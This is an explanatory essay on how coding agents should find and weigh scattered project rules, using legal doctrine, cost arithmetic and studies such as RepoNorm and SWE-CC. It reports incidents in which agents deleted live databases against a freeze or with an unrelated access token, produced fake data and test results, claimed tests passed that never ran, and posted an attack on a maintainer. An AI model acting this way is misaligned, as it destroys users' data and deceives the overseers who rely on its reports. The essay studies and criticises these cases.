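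The age of the code can help distinguish the two situations. If the newest modules follow the file's rule and the oldest don't, the project is probably moving towards it. If none of the newest modules follow it, the project has probably abandoned it.

What the rule protects also matters. Suppose three old modules in the payments library print account numbers to the logs. That doesn't show that the maintainers have dropped the ban, because customers still need its protection. The sentence that worked well in the experiment could do harm here if it led an agent to treat a leak in the existing code as a convention.

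### When the user asks for something else

A user's request can also conflict with a project's rule, such as when a user in a hurry tells the agent to skip the tests. Xu and Wu found that both harnesses put the instruction file in a user message ahead of the task. Under the Model Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank, so an OpenAI model should do as the user asks.

A user can direct the agent without having the authority to waive the project's rules. A maintainer can waive a library's rule about running tests. An outsider can skip the tests on their own copy but can't exempt a pull request from the rule. The agent can still do what an outsider asks, as long as it warns them that the project requires the tests and doesn't claim in the pull request to have run them.

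An agent has less room to compromise if the user wants to leave out the disclosure of AI help. Askell and colleagues expect Claude to be honest with people it isn't acting for, such as the other side in a negotiation, and maintainers are in a similar position. An agent should therefore refuse to tick a box saying that no AI helped. It should also refuse to submit a change to a project that bans AI contributions, though agents have rarely refused in practice.

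Most requests, like the one for the date fix, don't mention rules, and silence is not an instruction to ignore the contribution guide.

### Follow the file, follow the code, or ask

No single policy works for all of these conflicts.

| What the agent finds | Follow the file | Follow the code | Ask the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old line requires print, but every module uses logging | The new code won't match the rest | The new code matches | Rarely worth an interruption |
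| A recent line requires logging, but most modules still use print | The move to logging continues | The old style spreads | Worth it only if the dates don't settle the matter |
| The test command names a missing folder | No tests run | The agent finds the tests and runs them | Worth it if the agent can't find them |
| The logging ban is in force, but three old modules break it | The account numbers stay out of the logs | Another leak | Worth it if the task seems to need the numbers |

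The agent should ask when guessing would lose more on average than the question costs. Let q be the chance that the file is the current side, and suppose a wrong guess costs L whichever side the agent picks. If the agent picks the likelier side, its expected loss is L times the smaller of q and 1 − q. At the earlier price of $2 per question, it should ask about a $20 mistake if the chance of guessing wrong is above 10%, and about a $5 mistake if it is above 40%. It should never ask about a mistake that costs less than $4, because even a coin toss would lose less than $2 on average. A wrong choice between print and logging probably costs less than that, since a reviewer can correct it quickly.

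The two possible mistakes often have very different costs. If the agent obeys a logging ban that the project has dropped, the user might lose a dollar's worth of convenience while debugging. If it ignores a ban that is still in force, the loss might be $50,000. At those costs, the agent should obey the ban unless the chance that it still applies is below about one in 50,000. It doesn't need to ask anyone unless the task can't proceed without the banned logging.

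Neither experiment tested having the agent ask the user instead, since Xu and Wu's agents worked unattended and Mehtiyev and colleagues gave theirs only a bug report. When an agent can't ask, it can choose whichever option is easier to undo and report the conflict in its final reply. If neither option can be undone and a mistake would be serious, it should leave that step for the user.

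## Who should bear the cost of scattered rules: their writers, the tool makers, the users or the agent?

Every remedy for scattered rules takes someone's time or money. Maintainers could gather the rules into one file, harness developers could make agents open more files, and users could answer more questions. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that when several parties could each have prevented a loss, the loss should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to take the precaution if it is worth taking, and to accept the loss if it isn't.

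Hand's formula requires a court to decide whether the precaution was worthwhile. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested in 1972 that a court could leave that decision to whichever party was better placed to make it and act on it. This is an advantage for project rules, because a maintainer can guess fairly well how likely a given source file is to contain one, while an outsider hardly can.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) proposes a related test for harm by AI agents in general, based on how well each party could have prevented the harm and what resources each has to remedy it. The second consideration departs from Calabresi's idea because it favours making a large company pay even when a volunteer could have prevented the loss more cheaply.

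The coding agent can't bear the cost under either test, because it has no money. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, add that the law disciplines human agents through lost pay and damages, and that software isn't aware of such penalties the way a person is. Developers can train a model to behave differently, but then the developers are taking the precaution.

Different parties can also be best placed to handle different parts of the same rule. Agency law makes an agent liable on a contract if the other side didn't know that a principal existed, and Desai and Riedl explain that the agent is in the best position to share that fact. With the payments library's disclosure rule, the maintainers are best placed to tell people that they want AI help disclosed, but only the contributor's side can tell them whether AI helped.

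### One list for many sessions

Maintainers can probably avoid the cost of scattered rules most cheaply, since they wrote the rules or know who did. Suppose a maintainer needs two hours, at $100 an hour, to gather the payments library's rules into a short list. Without the list, a careful agent spends 50 cents a session opening files that might contain rules. Reading the list costs 2 cents, so each session saves 48 cents, and the savings cover the $200 after about 417 sessions. These figures and those in the table below are invented. The table's last column assumes that the rules change often enough to require half an hour of upkeep a month.

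| Sessions per month | Monthly saving | Time to recover $200 | Time with $50 of monthly upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $9.60 | 21 months | Never |
| 100 | $48 | 4 months | Never |
| 1,000 | $480 | 13 days | 14 days |

So the list may never pay for itself in a small project, or in a medium-sized one whose rules keep changing. If tokens become cheaper, the list saves less and the break-even point moves further away.

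The list also saves the 48 cents only if the agent would otherwise have searched, and most of the agents that Yang and colleagues tested wouldn't have. For those agents, the list is useful mainly because it prevents breaches. If it prevents one $20 breach in every 100 sessions, it saves 20 cents a session. For an agent that does search, this brings the total saving to 68 cents a session, and the list pays for itself after 295 sessions.

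But maintainers don't pay for other people's tokens. If they count only the breaches they have to clean up, they need 1,000 sessions to recover the $200. Between 295 and 1,000 sessions, the list is worth writing overall, but the maintainers have no financial reason to write it. A company that owns the repository and also pays for the agents doesn't have this gap. In a volunteer project, the gap is a fair argument for having users or tool makers do some of the work.

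### Does publishing a rule make everyone know it?

A maintainer who has written the list might expect in return that everyone who submits a change will be treated as knowing what it contains. Governments already have roughly this arrangement for the laws they publish.

*Federal Crop Ins. Corporation v. Merrill* (1947) concerned Idaho farmers who applied to a government-owned insurer to cover 460 acres of spring wheat. They told its local committee that 400 of those acres were reseeded winter wheat land, and the committee said the whole crop was insurable. The committee was wrong, because less than two months earlier the insurer had published regulations in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that excluded reseeded wheat. When drought destroyed most of the crop, the insurer refused to pay.

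Justice Frankfurter, writing for a majority of five, assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay. But he held that the regulations bound the farmers whether or not they knew about them, because Congress had made publication in the Register count as legal notice. The U.S. Supreme Court added that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority.

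Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to hold that every farmer knows what the Register contains, or even that it exists. A farmer who read it all would never need crop insurance, he wrote, because "he would never get time to plant any crops". An agent that had to read all 2,000 files in the payments library before fixing a date would have much the same problem.

The current statute, the U.S. Code's *Filing document as constructive notice* (2023), also protects people from unpublished rules. A document that an agency must by law publish in the Register isn't valid against someone who doesn't actually know about it until the agency has filed it and made a copy available to the public. After that, filing counts as sufficient notice to everyone affected, except where notice by publication is legally insufficient.

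A project could adopt both halves of this arrangement by naming one file as its register. A rule in that file would bind every contributor, while a rule anywhere else would bind only people who knew about it. The logging ban would bind hardly anyone until a maintainer copied it into the register, though printing account numbers would still be careless.

*Merrill* gives projects little support for demanding more than this, because a project isn't a government and Frankfurter assumed that a private company would have lost the case. If a maintainer tells a contributor that a change is fine as it stands, the project shouldn't later hold an unread rule against the contributor.

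*Lambert v. California* (1957) shows that even a government can't always hold people to a rule because it was published. A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime for a person with a felony conviction to stay in the city for more than five days without registering with the police. Virginia Lambert, who had a forgery conviction, had lived there for over seven years and said she hadn't known she had to register. The Supreme Court overturned her conviction by five votes to four. She had done nothing except live in the city, which gives nobody a reason to ask about such a register, and the state hadn't proved that she probably knew of the duty. Justice Douglas, who had joined Jackson's dissent in the wheat case, wrote the opinion. Frankfurter dissented and predicted that the decision would remain isolated.

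*Lambert* concerns criminal punishment, which is far more serious than a closed pull request. Its reasoning also wouldn't excuse an agent that misses the disclosure rule, because submitting a change should prompt a contributor to ask about rules. That reasoning would better fit a rule requiring everyone who keeps a copy of the repository to email the maintainers.

Company law once imposed a duty to read published documents but has largely abandoned it. Nineteenth-century English courts treated anyone who dealt with a company as knowing the constitution it had filed at a public registry. A supplier could lose a contract over an unread clause limiting the directors' powers. Under the *indoor management rule*, from *Royal British Bank v Turquand* (1856), outsiders still had to read the filed documents but didn't have to investigate what happened inside the company. In that case, the constitution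 allowed the directors to borrow if the shareholders passed a resolution, and the court held that a lender could assume they had passed one.

The UK's Companies Act 2006 goes much further. Section 40 protects anyone who deals with a company in good faith from limits that its constitution places on the directors. The outsider is "not bound to enquire" whether such limits exist. Insiders, such as the company's directors, get less protection.

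This fits Calabresi's idea, because a company can control its own directors more easily than every supplier can read its constitution. The idea applies less well to projects, because a company chooses its directors and sends them to make deals, while a project usually hasn't asked a stranger's agent for a pull request. The distinction between insiders and outsiders is more useful. A maintainer who runs an agent on their own project has less excuse for missing its rules than a stranger does.

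Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964) lists keeping rules secret as one of eight ways to fail to make law. Fuller thought it would be foolish to try to teach every citizen every law. But he argued that laws are worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred looks them up, partly because others follow the example of people who are better informed. Coding agents also follow others' example when they copy the conventions of existing code.

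Rex's other failures include making contradictory rules and changing rules too often, both common complaints about instruction files. Applied to projects, Fuller's argument means that maintainers must put their rules where people can find them and keep them reasonably stable, but don't have to make sure that everyone has read them. US courts require more of websites, which have to display their terms conspicuously.

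### Letting a tool gather the rules

Maintainers may not have to write the list themselves. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* introduced RepoNorm in October 2026. RepoNorm examines a repository once, before anyone assigns a task, and prepares pages of *norms* that many agents can reuse. These norms include recommendations and coding conventions as well as strict rules.

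RepoNorm finds written norms by scanning instruction files, documentation and configuration. It uses a language model to extract each norm, along with the files it covers, when it applies and any exceptions. It then checks that the supporting text exists and uses a model to judge whether that text supports the norm as stated. For example, "For new tests, use pytest" (a testing tool) doesn't support a norm telling agents to convert all the old tests.

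RepoNorm finds unwritten norms by having a model propose a convention and then looking for counterexamples. In Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates, some functions return a special "undefined" value for an empty list. The model might first propose that every function that reduces a list to one value does this. The function that adds up a list is a counterexample because it normally returns zero, so RepoNorm narrows the norm to functions that pick out a single item, such as the first or the largest. A final stage accepts each candidate, rejects it or sets it aside for review, and sometimes consults the project's history.

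RepoNorm files each accepted norm under the path where it applies, even if the evidence came from somewhere else. This is the right way to file the payments library's logging ban, because the norm would appear on the page for the whole repository.

The researchers tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks, each requesting a new feature in one of six fairly small Python projects. They had separately identified 160 norms that applied to at least one task. Three lightweight models tried every task with no extra guidance, with documentation from another tool called CodeWiki, and with RepoNorm's pages. The table shows the average share of applicable norms the models followed. Contribution norms cover extras such as tests, documentation and changelog entries.

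| Model | All norms, no guidance | All norms, CodeWiki | All norms, RepoNorm | Contribution norms, no guidance | Contribution norms, RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 33.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 63.9% | 62.2% | 68.7% | 32.2% | 43.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.6% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 25.3% | 33.3% |

Most of the improvement came from contribution norms, which an agent can ignore without breaking the feature. In one run without guidance, Qwen's change to Jinja passed all 171 functional checks but lacked the changelog entry that the contribution guide requires. CodeWiki's general documentation about how the code works made almost no difference. The share of features that worked was also 6 to 9 percentage points higher with RepoNorm than with no guidance, but this could be due to chance.

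Even with RepoNorm, DeepSeek wrote working code that satisfied every norm in only 10 of the 121 tasks, compared with 4 without guidance. RepoNorm's pages fully covered 35 of the 160 norms and partly covered another 28, and 14% of a sample of 300 entries contained a mistake. When an automated reviewer accepted more of the doubtful candidates, full coverage rose to 84 norms, but about a quarter of the sampled entries contained a mistake. A harness developer couldn't reasonably treat such a tool as a substitute for having the agent search the project, because finding nothing relevant in the pages is only weak evidence that no rule applies.

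Preparing the pages for one version of a project took about nine minutes and 10 million tokens on average. At the earlier price of $3 per million input tokens and an assumed $15 per million output tokens, that comes to about $37, less than a fifth of the cost of the maintainer's two hours. The researchers probably paid much less because they used a lightweight model.

But the agents used about a third more tokens per task with RepoNorm than without it, probably because they had more to read and more norms to carry out. So the saving of 48 cents a session didn't appear here, and the tool is worth its cost only if it prevents enough breaches. The pages can also go out of date, and RepoNorm can't yet update them very efficiently.

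### Checks that need no knowledge

An automatic check can enforce a rule even if the agent hasn't read it. For example, a project's server can reject every pull request that loads the banned package, whether or not the agent read the configuration file. Automatic checks could cover all five of the payments library's rules to some extent.

| Rule | Possible check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
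| Run all the tests | The server runs them on every pull request | Little, but the project pays for the tests |
| Disclose AI help | The server rejects a description that doesn't answer a question about AI | A false answer |
| Change the template, not the generated file | The server regenerates the file and compares the two versions | Little |
| Don't load a certain package | The server runs the linter | Unusual ways of loading it |
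| Keep account numbers out of the logs | The tests use fake account numbers and search the logs for them | Log lines that no test reaches |

Checks are better at confirming that something is present than that it is true. RepoNorm tested its own checks on deliberately compliant and non-compliant patches. The checks rejected no compliant patches and caught 302 of 341 planted violations. The 39 they missed all involved misleading documentation, because the checks looked for a change to the right document but couldn't judge whether the change was accurate.

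A check can also run on the user's machine. Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI* that Claude Code has hooks that can allow an action, deny it or ask the user first, and that Codex has approval policies for riskier operations. But a maintainer can't count on a hook running on a stranger's computer, whereas a check on the project's server applies to everyone, including people who write code by hand.

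When a program can test a rule, the maintainers can therefore often prevent violations more easily than anyone else, and writing the check may be a better use of their two hours than writing a list. A ban on AI contributions is an exception, because the server can't reliably recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself.

### What the agent read, the user counts as knowing

The usual legal way to hold users responsible would be *imputation*, which treats an agent's knowledge as the principal's. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement of Agency, a principal has notice of a fact that the agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the agent's duties.

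The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which homeowners hired roofers, who ordered shingles and opened the packages. The wrappers carried terms of purchase, including an arbitration clause. The court held that the homeowners couldn't plead ignorance of these terms, because notice to the roofers counted as notice to the homeowners. By analogy, when an agent opens CONTRIBUTING.md, its user counts as knowing the disclosure rule.

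DeMott explains that imputation doesn't cover facts that an agent merely should have known, such as termites in a building that an estate agent never inspected. The estate agent's client may still be liable to the buyer, but only if the client had a duty to inspect the building and left it to the agent. So if a coding agent never opens the guide, its user is responsible for the missed rule only if the user had a duty to check the guide. Under imputation alone, users would benefit from choosing agents that read as little as possible, although "reason to know" would still cover an agent that saw the guide in a list of files and ignored it.

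DeMott defends imputation by pointing to its effect on incentives. In one of her examples, Isabella sends Bernard to buy a property, and he discovers that someone else has an unrecorded claim on it. If Bernard gets paid only when the purchase goes through, he has a reason to keep quiet. Without imputation, Isabella would benefit from his silence. She chose Bernard and set the terms of his pay, so it's fair to charge her with what he knew.

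A user has less control over a coding agent than Isabella had over Bernard. The user chooses the product and writes the request, but the developer decides what behaviour to reward in training. If a developer rewards a model only for passing tests, DeMott's argument gives at least as much reason to hold the developer responsible as to hold the user responsible. Under another Restatement rule, principals are liable for their own negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt draws on this rule to suggest a comparable one for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

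The law also doesn't impute to a principal a fact that the agent had forgotten by the time it acted. Forgetting bad news can be convenient, so DeMott would rather courts presume that agents remember what they learned recently. The exception matters for a coding agent because its memory is limited. A complete log could settle whether the agent still had the disclosure rule in its context window when it wrote the pull request.

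Under US law, where an agent learned a fact usually doesn't matter. An English court was more lenient in 1884, when it refused to treat a company as knowing something its secretary had heard at a family gathering. The US approach could treat a user as knowing a project rule that the model picked up in training, which seems too harsh unless the model recalls the rule during the task.

A principal's knowledge is not imputed to the agent. So if a user doesn't tell a new session about the maintainers' earlier complaint, only the user is at fault. The user is also clearly the one who could most easily have prevented the problem, since passing the complaint on takes one sentence.

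### A duty for developers

Yao would instead put much of the responsibility on developers, through a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four requirements:

- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets the user's confirmation before taking it. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, or has significant financial or legal consequences.
- The interface shows the sources of the agent's advice and how uncertain it is.
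- The agent checks periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goals.
- The developer, or the company that deploys the agent, keeps tamper-evident logs.

Yao compares a user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent with a client who hires an independent contractor. The client generally isn't liable for harm caused by the contractor's methods. With an AI agent, responsibility would move to the company that gave the agent its powers without suitable limits. Users who knowingly switch off confirmations would take on a larger share.

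In one of Yao's cases, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code change. The agent's operator had reportedly allowed it to open pull requests and write blog posts, and hadn't reviewed the attack before it appeared.

The standard would probably have required a confirmation before that post. It helps less with ordinary project rules. The agent would have to ask before opening a pull request, because that affects a third party, but a user who hasn't read the contribution guide may well approve one that breaks it. Checking the agent's work against the user's goals wouldn't reveal the maintainers' rules either. Yao also acknowledges that users may get used to confirmations and stop paying attention to them.

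A fifth requirement would fill most of this gap. Before submitting work to someone else's project, the agent would have to open the files where projects usually keep their rules. This would suit Yao's approach, under which courts check whether a product has specific features rather than whether a model's output was reasonable. The logs would record whether the agent had opened the files, and Yao would hold missing logs against whoever controlled the logging.

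Kolt warns that a higher standard for specialised agents could discourage well-resourced companies from building them. A duty to open one or two files is unlikely to have that effect, because a contribution guide costs only a few cents to read and, by the reading inequality, is worth many times that.

### Older projects

If maintainers had to gather their rules in one place before those rules could bind anyone, older projects would lose protection they now have. Many have guides written for human contributors before coding agents existed. Most of the projects in Zarzycki's census still have no instruction file, and a project with one overworked volunteer may never get one. It also seems unfair to make these maintainers fix a problem that other people's tools created. This objection carries little weight under Calabresi's test, because the party who caused a problem isn't always the one who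 can solve it with the least effort.

For rules in the customary places, though, the test itself favours the older projects. If 10,000 of them each spent $200 on a list, the total would be $2 million. Suppose a harness developer could make its agent open the contribution guide before submitting a pull request for $50,000, plus 5 cents a session. The remaining $1.95 million would pay for 39 million sessions. The change would also protect projects that have nobody to write a list.

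This wouldn't find the logging ban. The maintainers could still prevent the problem with the least effort if they remember that the comment exists, because they could copy it into AGENTS.md in a minute. If everyone who remembered it has left the project, a tool like RepoNorm might find it, but it fully covers only 22% of norms, so nobody should count on it.

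## Which standard of diligence handles the hard cases best?

Deciding who pays for scattered rules doesn't settle how much an agent should have read before it changed the code. At least five standards are possible. No court or study has compared them for codebases, so the comparison below is this text's own reasoning. They differ in which rules the agent answers for:

- *Loaded or told*: only the rules that the harness loaded or that someone told the agent.
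- *Whole repository*: every rule in the repository.
- *Customary places*: the rules in files where contributors ordinarily look, such as the README, the contribution guide and the instruction files.
- *Cost calculation*: the rules in whatever was worth reading in that particular case.
- *Warning signs*: the rules in the customary places, plus any that a warning sign met during the work would have led the agent to. Before an irreversible act, the agent must also search more deeply or ask the user.

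If an agent answers for a rule, breaking the rule counts as a fault in its work, and the people behind the agent have to correct the fault. Under all five standards, the agent answers for any binding rule it has read, but never for an outdated rule or one from another project.

### What each standard has going for it

The loaded-or-told standard is the easiest to apply, because a log of the context window is enough to settle most disputes. It also gives maintainers a good reason to copy important rules into AGENTS.md. But the standard rewards agents for reading less, and most popular projects have no instruction file to load.

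The whole-repository standard protects projects that have never had time to tidy their rules. It makes most sense as a way of deciding who pays for breaches. If a company that sells coding agents had to fix every breach its agents committed, it would have a reason to find cheaper ways of searching. The standard is too harsh as a test of diligence, because an agent that had read 1,999 of the payments library's 2,000 files would still be at fault for missing a rule in the last one.

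Under the customary-places standard, both sides know in advance where to write rules and where to look for them. A similar approach already works for crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines. Since 1994, websites have put their rules for crawlers in a file called robots.txt at the top of the site. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, describes this convention as a proposed internet standard. A crawler that follows it doesn't have to search the whole site for rules. Repositories have several customary places instead of one, but the list is still short.

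The cost calculation is in theory the best of the five because it adjusts the search to the stakes, but in practice it depends on guesses. With the figures used earlier, a random source file becomes worth reading once the average loss from a breach passes about $42, and one honest person could easily estimate that loss at $20 while another estimates it at $100.

The warning-signs standard keeps the short list for ordinary work and adds to it only when a warning sign in the work calls for more. Its drawback is that somebody has to decide what counts as a sign.

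### Verdicts on the five rules

Suppose the harness loads the payments library's AGENTS.md, and the agent then breaks all five rules. It skips the tests and never opens CONTRIBUTING.md. It reads only the lines around the bug and corrects the date in the generated file. It imports the banned package without running the linter, and it leaves in a log line that prints the whole payment record. In the table, "Yes" means the agent is responsible for the breach.

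| Rule | Loaded or told | Whole repository | Customary places | Cost calculation | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run all the tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Disclose AI help | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Change the template, not the generated file | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Don't import a certain package | No | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Keep account numbers out of the logs | No | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |

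If a private CLAUDE.local.md had caused Claude Code to skip AGENTS.md, the loaded-or-told verdict on Rule 1 would change to "no". The other four verdicts would stay the same, because AGENTS.md is a customary place whether or not the harness loads it. Rule 2 is a strong reason to reject the loaded-or-told standard, because that standard excuses the agent from opening a file that costs a few cents to read and that every experienced contributor knows about.

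Rule 3 shows a worse problem with that standard, which is that it excuses an agent for taking less care. An agent that opens the whole file sees the warning and has to obey it, but an agent that opens forty lines in the middle is not held to it.

Under the customary-places standard, the verdict on Rule 3 depends on whether the top of a file is a customary place. It should count as one when the agent is about to edit the file. Programs that generate code often put a notice there because anyone who opens the file will see it. Reading the first 20 lines might cost a quarter of a cent. Assuming a $20 loss and the chances of breach and compliance given earlier, that is worth paying if more than about one file in 1,900 has such a warning.

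Code that looks machine-made is a warning sign, but the agent shouldn't be excused just because generated code looks handwritten. The warning-signs standard therefore works better if its customary places include the top of every file the agent edits. The "yes" in the table assumes this.

Rule 4 matters less because a check on the project's server would probably catch the import. Whether running the linter counts as looking in a customary place depends on how "customary place" is defined. Either way, running it takes very little effort, and importing an outside package that no other module uses is a fair warning that a rule may apply.

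Rule 5 is the hardest case because the comment is far from where the agent was working and the loss could be large. Under the cost calculation, one text search was clearly worth running once the agent had written its log line. Reading the whole library was worthwhile only if the potential loss was large enough, so the verdict is open if a search would have missed the comment. Under the warning-signs standard, the agent is at fault because printing a complete payment record is itself a warning sign.

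The agent had an easier option than searching for the rule. It added the line only to see what the date function received, so it could have deleted the line before submitting or printed only the date. A standard that makes agents hesitate before risky acts will often prevent the harm even if no one finds the rule.

Suppose instead that the agent wants to keep the line and does search, but the comment refers to "PANs", the card industry's term for account numbers. If a few sensible searches find nothing, the agent has a good excuse for missing the comment, as the buyer did in *Williamson v. Brown*. That doesn't excuse the leak itself, because the danger of logging account numbers was obvious without the comment.

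The standard also has to excuse some agents, or it would amount to the whole-repository standard. If the agent logs only a field called "ref", which in this library happens to contain the account number, nothing it sees suggests a problem. It breaks Rule 5 without being at fault, and the maintainers should move the rule somewhere more visible.

### When the rules won't load

Suppose the contribution guide links to an AI policy on the project's website, and the agent gets an error when it tries to open the page. It submits the change anyway, omitting a statement the policy requires. Errors like this were common in SWE-CC.

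The agent is not at fault under the loaded-or-told standard, and it wouldn't be even if it had never tried. Oddly, it is also not at fault under the whole-repository standard, because the page is on a website, outside the repository. Under the other three standards, the answer depends on how much the attempt counts.

Crawlers face the same problem with robots.txt. Under the standard that Koster and colleagues wrote, a crawler may visit any page if the server replies that the file is unavailable, usually with an error code in the 400s. If the network fails, or the server fails with a code in the 500s, the crawler must assume that the site forbids everything. If this lasts a reasonably long time, such as 30 days, the crawler may treat the file as unavailable.

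A coding agent needs to be more careful with codes in the 400s, such as 404 (the page doesn't exist) and 403 (the server refuses to show it). If the agent guesses a file name and finds nothing, it can reasonably conclude that the project has no such file. But when the contribution guide links to a policy, either error probably means that the page has moved or is restricted, not that there is no policy.

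When a page of project rules fails to load, the error is a warning sign that the agent may be missing rules. The agent should retry once and look for a copy in the repository. If that fails, it can still finish the fix on the user's own machine, which harms nobody, and hold back the pull request until the user, who may be able to open the page in a browser, decides what to do. Trying to read the page excuses the agent only if it then clearly reports the failure.

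Yang and colleagues used a more generous standard in a different setting, giving agents credit for running a required check even if it failed or hit a resource limit. That was fair because the rule required only that the check run. But an agent that tries and fails to read a policy knows no more about it than before.

An agent that receives only part of a file is immediately responsible for knowing the rules in that part. The robots.txt standard similarly requires crawlers to follow whatever lines they can parse.

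### One agent reads and another edits

Some harnesses let an agent hand part of its task to a second agent, or *subagent*. Suppose the main agent has read the customary files and also come across the logging ban. It gives a subagent the file with the date bug and tells it only to fix the date. The subagent corrects the generated file and leaves in a line that logs the payment record.

If we judge each agent separately, the loaded-or-told standard excuses both the subagent, because nobody told it about the rules, and the main agent, because it didn't write the code. A developer could exploit this by having one agent read the rules and deliberately keeping the one that writes the code uninformed. The customary-places standard, by contrast, would require too much repeated reading. If 20 subagents each had to open the contribution guide, at 5 cents a time, the user would pay a dollar, when the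 main agent could have passed on the relevant sentences for almost nothing.

It makes more sense to treat everything in one session as the work of a single contributor. The maintainers receive one pull request, and how many agents worked on it doesn't matter to them. That contributor had actual notice of the logging ban and so has no excuse for breaking it.

A developer who wants to prevent a repeat still needs to know which step failed. The main agent should have passed on the logging ban. The subagent should have read the top of the file, because it was making the edit. It should also have hesitated before logging a payment record, and it could have asked the main agent without interrupting a person. Running all the tests and disclosing AI help remain the main agent's job, since it submits the pull request.

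Likewise, when a subagent does the reading, the main agent can't safely rely on a report of "no rules found" unless the report also lists which files the subagent opened and what it searched for.

### A freeze that nobody had to look for

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. It had also produced fake data and test results. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion removed records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

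All five standards give the same verdict here because Lemkin had stated the freeze outright and the agent had actual notice. Dang and colleagues reasonably cite the incident as a reason to audit whether agents follow a project's rules, but it is a poor argument for making agents search more.

Lemkin also said he had told the agent something "eleven times in ALL CAPS". The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes this remark after describing 4,000 made-up records, so he may not have been referring to the freeze.

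The freeze instruction may no longer have been in the context window when the agent acted. The agent later admitted breaking its instructions, but a model can write a plausible confession from the accusation alone, so the admission doesn't settle whether the instruction was still there. Its absence would be a poor excuse anyway, since a user who has announced a freeze shouldn't have to keep repeating it. The tool maker is responsible for keeping the instruction in context or enforcing it. Lemkin complained that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of development and live databases, and said the company was working on a planning-only mode for the agent.

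The deletion of another company's database is a better test of the standards. In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the company's systems, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held both the live data and Railway's backups of it.

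The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't read Railway's documentation. It quoted a rule against running destructive commands in git, the program that manages a repository's history, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so someone applying the loaded-or-told standard literally could say this rule didn't cover it. The agent also quoted an instruction never to guess, which does cover the deletion but gives little idea of what to check. Railway's documentation isn't part of the repository, so neither the customary-places nor the whole-repository standard would have required the agent to read it.

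Under the warning-signs standard, the agent clearly had to check what it was about to delete or ask first, because deletion is irreversible. If it had asked, the wording would have mattered. Crane hadn't known that the token could delete volumes. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reports that he also hadn't known the backups shared a volume with the data. He might have said yes if the agent had asked only whether it could delete a staging volume. To make the question useful, the agent would also have needed to tell him that it hadn't checked whether the live system used the same volume.

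Railway later helped recover the data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. The agent had no reason to count on that, so the recovery doesn't make the deletion any less careless.

### How an agent can show that it looked

Yao would make the harness's logs the main evidence in court and use them to judge the step that did the harm rather than the whole incident. A court could then find that an agent was careful about the date but careless about the log line in the same session.

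The finished code often doesn't show whether an agent followed the rules. In the SWE-CC runs that fixed the bug, Dang and colleagues found that 50.3% of the violations were in the agents' steps. One example is failing to run the tests before committing. An agent's description of its work is weaker evidence than the command log. Yang and colleagues found agents claiming that all tests had passed when the log showed no matching check, and counted these claims as violations.

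Besides file names, a log should record the text that the model received and when each file was opened. Dang and colleagues warn that the web view of a pull-request template leaves out hidden comments, which can make a rule appear reversed. Timing matters because most of the policy reading that Yang and colleagues recorded took place only after a message had named the broken rule, so it is not evidence of earlier diligence.

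Even a full log can leave it unclear whether an agent followed a rule. Using programs, Dang and colleagues could determine compliance with only about 27% of the code-quality rules that applied, often because the log lacked evidence such as the result of a full test run.

Maintainers usually see none of this, because the log stays with the user. An agent can tell them what it checked in a few lines of the pull request:

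> I read AGENTS.md, CONTRIBUTING.md and the top of the date file. I searched for "account number" and found no rule. I could not open the AI policy page after two attempts.

The last sentence is probably the most useful, because it tells the maintainers what the agent missed. Dang and colleagues similarly required the model that collected their rules to record pages that failed to load and sections that contained no rules, since otherwise nobody could tell an empty source from an overlooked one. They had seen the model state rules from memory without opening the page, so the harness should fill in the list of files from its own log.

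If a warning sign should have prompted a search, the agent's side should have to show that the search took place, because it has the log.

### Reading for show, and hiding the rules

Any standard that depends on logs gives agents a reason to open files just to leave a record. The risk is real, since the agents in SWE-CC broke many of the rules in a file they had just opened. But an agent that opens a file for show is worse off, because having the text in its context window gives it actual notice, and it can no longer plead ignorance.

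An auditor can also ask what the agent did because of each rule. Dang and colleagues had a model explain how it classified each rule, and they treated an explanation that would fit two different rules equally well as a sign of duplicates or boilerplate. The same test would expose a note that reads only "reviewed all applicable guidelines".

Counting broken rules creates a different incentive, to do less. In one of Dang and colleagues' examples, a one-line commit with no pull-request text triggers six rules and passes them all, while a fuller submission triggers 24 and passes 23. The fuller one is more useful to a reviewer but scores lower.

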